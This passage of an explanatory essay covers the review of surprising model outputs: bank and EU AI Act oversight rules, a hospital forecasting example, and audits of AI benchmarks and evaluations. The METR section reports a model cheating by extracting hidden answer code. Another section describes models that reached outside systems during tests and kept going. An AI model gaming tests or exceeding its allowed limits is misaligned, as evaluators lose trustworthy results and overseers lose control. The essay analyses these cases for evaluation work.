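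At JPMorgan, a risk manager with the expertise to find the faulty formula would also have needed the freedom to report it and the power to stop the office from using the model. The earlier methods for exposing assumptions also depend on someone having the authority to act on the results.

Under the 2011 text, when a model's forecast is wrong, analysts should determine whether the cause was an important omission, another mistake such as assuming a straight-line relationship, or chance. Banks should test an adjusted model alongside the original. If the new one doesn't do better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the old one. Banks should also track how often staff override a model, because frequent or consistently successful overrides suggest that it needs revising. The hospital could start tracking overrides now by recording every forecast a manager changes and whether her number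 turned out to be closer.

The revised guidance is explicitly not enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A flexible approach makes sense for minor models, since fully reviewing each one would take time away from the important ones. But a risk manager under pressure from traders may find it harder to insist on a review that nobody requires.

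The guidance also has gaps. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The hospital's formula, which only multiplies two numbers, would probably not count as a model even if a bank used it. Yet its wrong assumption could waste tens of thousands of pounds, so a reviewer should consider how much depends on an output as well as how complicated the calculation is. The regulators also excluded generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use them.

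### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It covers high-risk AI systems, including some that assess people's creditworthiness or prioritise emergency patients. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can

- understand the system's limits and detect anomalies and unexpected performance,
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output,
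- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use it, or override it, and
- stop the system safely.

The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as many medical devices.

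Adding a warning about automation bias to a company's manual is unlikely, by itself, to change how staff behave. In Skitka's experiments, telling students to verify didn't help, and even training about the two types of error reduced only one of them. Making contrary evidence easy to see and giving staff time to check it would probably help more.

Article 14 also sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Skitka found that adding a second person didn't help, but her pairs worked together. Separate checks could work better if neither person knows what the other decided.

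The article deals mainly with people who trust a system too much. Someone who notices an anomaly and blames bad data could meet the article's requirement to detect unexpected performance and still be wrong about the cause. An organisation needs its own standard for accepting bad data as the explanation.

### A closing record

A closing record is a short document that sets out what staff have shown about a surprising output and what they have not. Here is one for the forecast of 130 beds at the invented hospital:

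| What the reviewer asks | What staff wrote |
|---|---|
| Can you reproduce the surprise? | Yes. The saved file, settings and software version give 130 again. |
| Can you switch the cause off and on? | Yes. Giving the ten same-day patients a stay of half a day lowers the forecast to 85. Restoring five days brings it back to 130. |
| What evidence is there outside the model? | Discharge records show ten same-day patients a day, and the wards counted about 85 full beds. |
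| Which other outputs does this affect? | All forecasts since the same-day unit opened. One from its first week falls from 100 to 91. |
| Which assumptions did you consider? | Equal stays: false. Steady arrivals: true for the past three weeks. Admissions don't depend on how full the hospital is: not tested. |
| What is still open? | Whether surgeons postpone operations when the wards are full. The operations manager will report by 1 December. |

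Staff first reproduce the surprising output, because otherwise they can't test a suspected cause. They need the original file, as someone may have corrected the records since the original run.

The off-and-on test shows that a particular change accounts for the surprise, but not that the change is right. An analyst could also lower the forecast from 130 to 85 by cutting the average stay from five days to 3.27, or by deleting nine real patients a day, and raise it again by undoing either change. The reviewer therefore needs evidence from outside the model, such as the discharge records. The reviewer should also ask for one change at a time, because if a clerk cleans the file while a programmer updates the software, nobody will know which change solved the problem.

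Rechecking other outputs can reveal errors that nobody noticed. In the same-day unit's first week, it treated two patients a day while the wards admitted the usual 18. The software forecast 20 × 5 = 100 beds, which was within the manager's range, but the correct figure was

(18 × 5) + (2 × 0.5) = 91 beds.

The row on assumptions should include the ones staff didn't test, marked "not tested", so that the next person has somewhere to start. A reader could take a blank space to mean there was nothing to consider.

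Sometimes staff can't show a cause. Suppose that a later forecast of 125 beds falls to 95 when someone runs it again the next morning, and nobody saved the original file. The record should read: "We could not reproduce the forecast or show a cause. Nurses were on call for two days. The software now saves its input file every night. The forecasting manager will review this by 1 February, or after the next surprise." Staff should not write "data glitch, resolved", because no one has shown that there was a glitch.

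The hospital can leave a case like this open without investigating it indefinitely, as long as it counts the days when the forecast fails. Suppose the two-group model gives a range that should contain the actual number of occupied beds on 98 days out of 100. Following Basel, the staff count a day as an exception if the number falls outside the range or they have lost the forecast. If the range is right and the days are independent, the chance of five or more exceptions in 100 days is only about 5%. The Basel Committee's method for setting its zones would start the amber zone at five exceptions and the red zone at nine. At five, the model's owner would have to show that the model is still sound. At nine, the managers would presume that it is wrong and stop relying on it alone to book nurses, even if every exception had a good explanation.

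## Surprising results in AI evaluations and from AI investigators

Like the managers of the invented hospital, a company deciding whether to release an AI model must decide how far to rely on a number from software. These numbers come from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of problems, and software usually marks the answers.

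A surprisingly low score might mean that the model is weak. It might also mean that the answer key is wrong, that somebody set the test up badly, or that the test doesn't measure what people think it does.

### How often the test was wrong

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model reads a bug description and changes the code, and it solves the problem if the new code passes tests that the model can't see. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the models or the problems caused the slowdown.

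The company reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, rather than a random sample. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that the description didn't. One test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests covered work that the description left out, such as repairs for three bugs when it mentioned only one. The other seven had various other flaws.

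Those 82 problems are 16% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because this audit did not cover the other 362. Three experts had reviewed every problem in 2024 to remove flaws of this kind, but they evidently missed many.

Flaws are much more common among failed problems because flawed problems cause failures. Suppose that 20 out of 100 problems are flawed, and that a strong model solves 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the flawed ones. It fails 8 sound problems and 18 flawed ones, so 69% of its failures involve a flawed problem. A weak model that solves only 30% of the sound problems fails 56 of those and the same 18 flawed ones, so the share falls to 24%. Suspecting the test therefore becomes more reasonable as models improve.

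An audit of failures can't find tasks that models pass for the wrong reason. OpenAI noticed some of these because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task description never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the setting from the software's release notes. The company then used GPT-5 to question three leading models, including one each from Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks, so they had probably seen those tasks in training.

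OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. After AI agents examined these, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 broken. Human engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken.

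The company counted all 445 unflagged tasks as sound when it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The estimate is too low if the filter missed some broken tasks, but it could also be too high if reviewers were more inclined to find fault with tasks they knew had been flagged. Mixing some unflagged tasks into the review without telling the reviewers would have helped measure both errors.

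Models could also pass some of the 200 "broken" tasks. If all 200 had been impossible, no model could have passed more than 531 of the 731 tasks, or 73%. A model that scored 80.3% passed about 587, including at least 56 of the broken ones. Some tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

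FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an even higher error rate. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

| Benchmark | Problems | How reviewers chose what to examine closely | Flawed, as a share of those examined | Flawed, as a share of the benchmark |
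|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that one model often failed | 59% | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 286 that a filter flagged | 70% to 87% | 27% to 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | The whole set, with AI assistance | 42% | 42% |

The FrontierMath figure is the only one of the three that comes from a review of the whole benchmark. It may include some minor errors, since the earlier notice counted only fatal ones. Epoch AI also said in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the corrected version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability. Correcting a wrong answer key would raise a good model's score, but newer models may account for some of the increase.

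These error rates make a faulty test a reasonable first suspicion when a strong model fails a problem. Reading one problem and its tests is also quick, so this check ranks high when investigators divide the probability of each cause by the time it takes to check. They should also read some of the problems the model passed.

### Measuring AI by the length of a task

Correcting the problems doesn't settle how to turn a model's results into a single number. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. In a piece published by METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors warns that many people overstate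 its precision.

METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β).

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1 ÷ 2. Suppose that h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. The model should then succeed on 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is

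12 × (1/4)^(1 ÷ 0.6) = about 1.2 hours.

The same model therefore has a horizon of 12 hours or just over one, depending on how reliable it needs to be.

In a note from March 2026, METR (2026) examined how far these results depend on the analysis. It had just corrected a mistake in its calculation that made every curve slightly too shallow, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. That was a fault. The note then changed several assumptions that METR could reasonably have made differently. These are some of the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time:

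| Calculation | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Adjusting for uncertainty in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for uncertainty | 5 h 20 min |

The second row looks impossible, because giving the model a better record shortened its horizon by three hours. A steep curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so even a few careless failures there make the software fit a shallower one. A shallower curve also falls more slowly on long tasks, so it crosses 50% later. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it had little data to correct the curve at that end.

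Leaving out the public tasks tests whether a model might have seen the answers. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Claude Opus 4.6 on them. METR suspects that the result dropped because a few of the public tasks involve optimising something, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at. A handful of tasks could therefore move the result by almost five hours.

The human times are uncertain because METR sometimes has to estimate them. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. The longest tasks probably take less time than estimated, since some rank among the longest only because somebody overestimated them. The adjustment in the table is rough, and for the most capable models METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

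METR notes that reasonable choices mostly stay inside its published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in both directions. It also tested how well the rival curves predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, and the best one gave every model the same β. Working back from METR's adjusted figures gives about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 under that curve, before any adjustment for uncertain human times.

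The curve also assumes that a tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for a model than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The relaxed curve also predicted held-out results better.

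The growth rate may be more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that a systematic error could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while their doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the growth rate. For example, horizons of one and two hours would become 2.3 and 4.6 hours, and the second would still be twice the first.

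That protection fails when an error affects some models more than others. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. METR (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, so this drop of about a fifth came from the change in tasks.

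### Does a cheat count as a success?

In June 2026, METR detected more cheating in its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in those of any other public model it had tested the same way. This surprising result forced METR to decide what it was measuring. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

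METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

How METR counts cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails four and cheats on four. Its success rate is 2 out of 10 if METR counts cheating as failure, 6 out of 10 if it counts cheating as success, and 2 out of 6 if it drops the cheating attempts.

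Each rule for scoring cheating assumes something different about what the model could have done. Counting cheats as failures assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly. Leaving them out assumes the tasks on which it cheated are similar to the others, although a model might cheat mainly on tasks it finds hard. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes measures something other than usefulness, since a stolen answer key doesn't help a user who wants working software.

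METR can't choose between these rules by doing more careful arithmetic, but it could learn more by removing the shortcuts and running the same tasks again. If the model then solved most of them, that would show the standard rule's estimate was too low. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors. Using outside evidence was sensible, although OpenAI, which made the model, supplied some of it. The trend is also a weak check on a surprising result, because a model that really was far ahead would not fit the trend either.

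A safety reviewer may learn more from the model's cheating than from any of the time-horizon estimates, because a model that looks for hidden answers in a test may also take forbidden shortcuts at work. Reporting only the 11.3-hour estimate would leave out the cheating.

METR has since published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). It added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models continued to improve quickly on some measures, but METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The original time horizon came mostly from tasks that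 software could mark, so it was weak evidence about work that depends on judgement.

### When developers blame the set-up

In 2026, AI developers blamed misconfigured tests for several incidents in which models reached outside systems. A wrong network setting can explain why a model was able to reach an outside system, but not why it continued after doing so.

"The test was misconfigured" is an incomplete explanation even when it is true, because the incident needed both an open route and a model that used it. A fault tree would place these two causes below an AND gate. Closing the route prevents the same incident from recurring, so the repair will appear to have worked. But it doesn't change the model's behaviour, and the model may do the same wherever somebody else leaves a route open.

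A model may have continued after reaching an outside system because it treated that system as part of the exercise, or because its instructions did not specify where the exercise ended. It may also tend to pursue tasks past the limits it has been given. Investigators can test these explanations by running the model in a sealed copy of the test with an open route to an imitation of the outside system.

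Suppose the model takes the route in 30 of 100 runs with the original instructions, and the investigators then add a list of the systems it may use. If it takes the route in only 2 of the next 100 runs, unclear instructions explain most of the behaviour. If it still takes the route in 28, unclear instructions explain very little of it, and the investigators should question their assumptions about the model.

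### AI auditors and the tools they trust

People increasingly use language models to look for faults, such as security flaws in code. These models often receive notes from a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether the models notice when the notes are wrong.

They used 916 pairs of functions written in C or C++. One function in each pair had a known security flaw, and the other was the repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four companies carried out 16,572 audits. Some audits had no notes, and others had true notes about all the operations, only the relevant ones, or only unrelated ones. The remaining audits included one of two kinds of false note:

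- A false assurance claimed that a flawed function contained the safety check it lacked.
- A false alarm claimed that a repaired function lacked the safety check the repair had added.

Liu and Gao found that false assurances about code reduced models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often than false assurances. Seven new models showed the same difference in a planned replication. The models had the code, so they could have checked either kind of claim. True notes improved accuracy by only about 2 points, which could be due to chance.

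Liu and Gao explain that an alarm prompts the model to look for the missing safety check, which it then finds, while an assurance gives it nothing to look for. People with automation bias also overlook problems when an aid gives them no cue, but this similarity doesn't show that people and models do so for the same reason. The size of the effect also varied between models, partly because an alarm can rarely change the verdict of a model that already flags nearly every function as unsafe.

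The models' failures probably did not come from an inability to read code. In a preliminary test with one model, Liu and Gao checked 337 of its statements about the structure of short programs and found no errors. The same model then audited 30 pairs of functions. It judged 10 pairs correctly without notes and 11 with them, but only 5 or 6 when the notes came as a checklist. After working through the checklist, it was more likely to call a function safe. The sample is small, but completing a checklist may falsely reassure a model, as it can a person.

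Telling models to be careful did not reliably help. The most promising wording, which presented assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points at first but failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new data. Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. A model checked each note against the code in its own request, and the auditor then saw which notes had failed. With false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points on 300 new pairs. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant.

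The hypothetical hospital could use the same approach if it asked a language model to investigate the forecast of 130 beds. A separate step should check messages such as "no duplicates found" against the admissions file before the model sees them.

The SWE-bench Pro audit may show a similar weakness. Human engineers judged that tests that checked too little were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents and a researcher. Such tests can give false assurance by letting bad code pass. However, OpenAI found that the engineers were stricter in general, so the difference may have nothing to do with trust in passing tests.

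### Do AI research agents revise their hypotheses?

A research agent is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and interprets the results. When a result contradicts its hypothesis, it can attribute the result to a fault in its data or code, or it can revise the hypothesis. The molecular biologists whose laboratory meetings Kevin Dunbar studied faced the same choice, and they first blamed the method for most of their surprising results.

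Many agents have no explicit hypothesis to revise. *EvoSCM* (2026) observes that laboratory agents typically don't keep a model of the underlying mechanism to test against results. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes that current systems judge hypotheses by experimental scores or rules of thumb, without assigning probabilities to competing hypotheses and updating them.

This could lead an agent to make the hospital's calibration mistake. If the agent kept whichever formula best matched last month's ward counts, it might settle on the average stay of 3.27 days and score well, without recording that it had assumed all patients are alike.

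In experiments reported in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its work could repeatedly form and test hypotheses, but planning alone did not lead it to revise its beliefs explicitly. It was also difficult to trace which evidence had changed the agent's view. The researchers therefore designed a protocol in which the agent gives each hypothesis a starting probability and ties every later change to a particular piece of evidence.

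With such a record, a reviewer can see, for example, that the agent lowered a probability from 70% to 60% after a failed experiment, and ask why the drop wasn't larger. But the agent assigns the probabilities itself, so even a complete record can contain poor judgements. The record may also differ from what actually determined the agent's next step.

None of these findings shows whether agents tend to blame data and code when a result contradicts their hypothesis. To test this directly, researchers could give an agent 100 cases with equally surprising results, 50 caused by a planted error in the data and 50 by a wrong assumption. The agent would be able to discover either cause and would have to name one. If it blamed the data in 45 of the cases with a planted error and 5 of the others, it would be distinguishing them well. If it blamed the data in 45 and 40, its diagnoses of a data error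 would be little better than chance.
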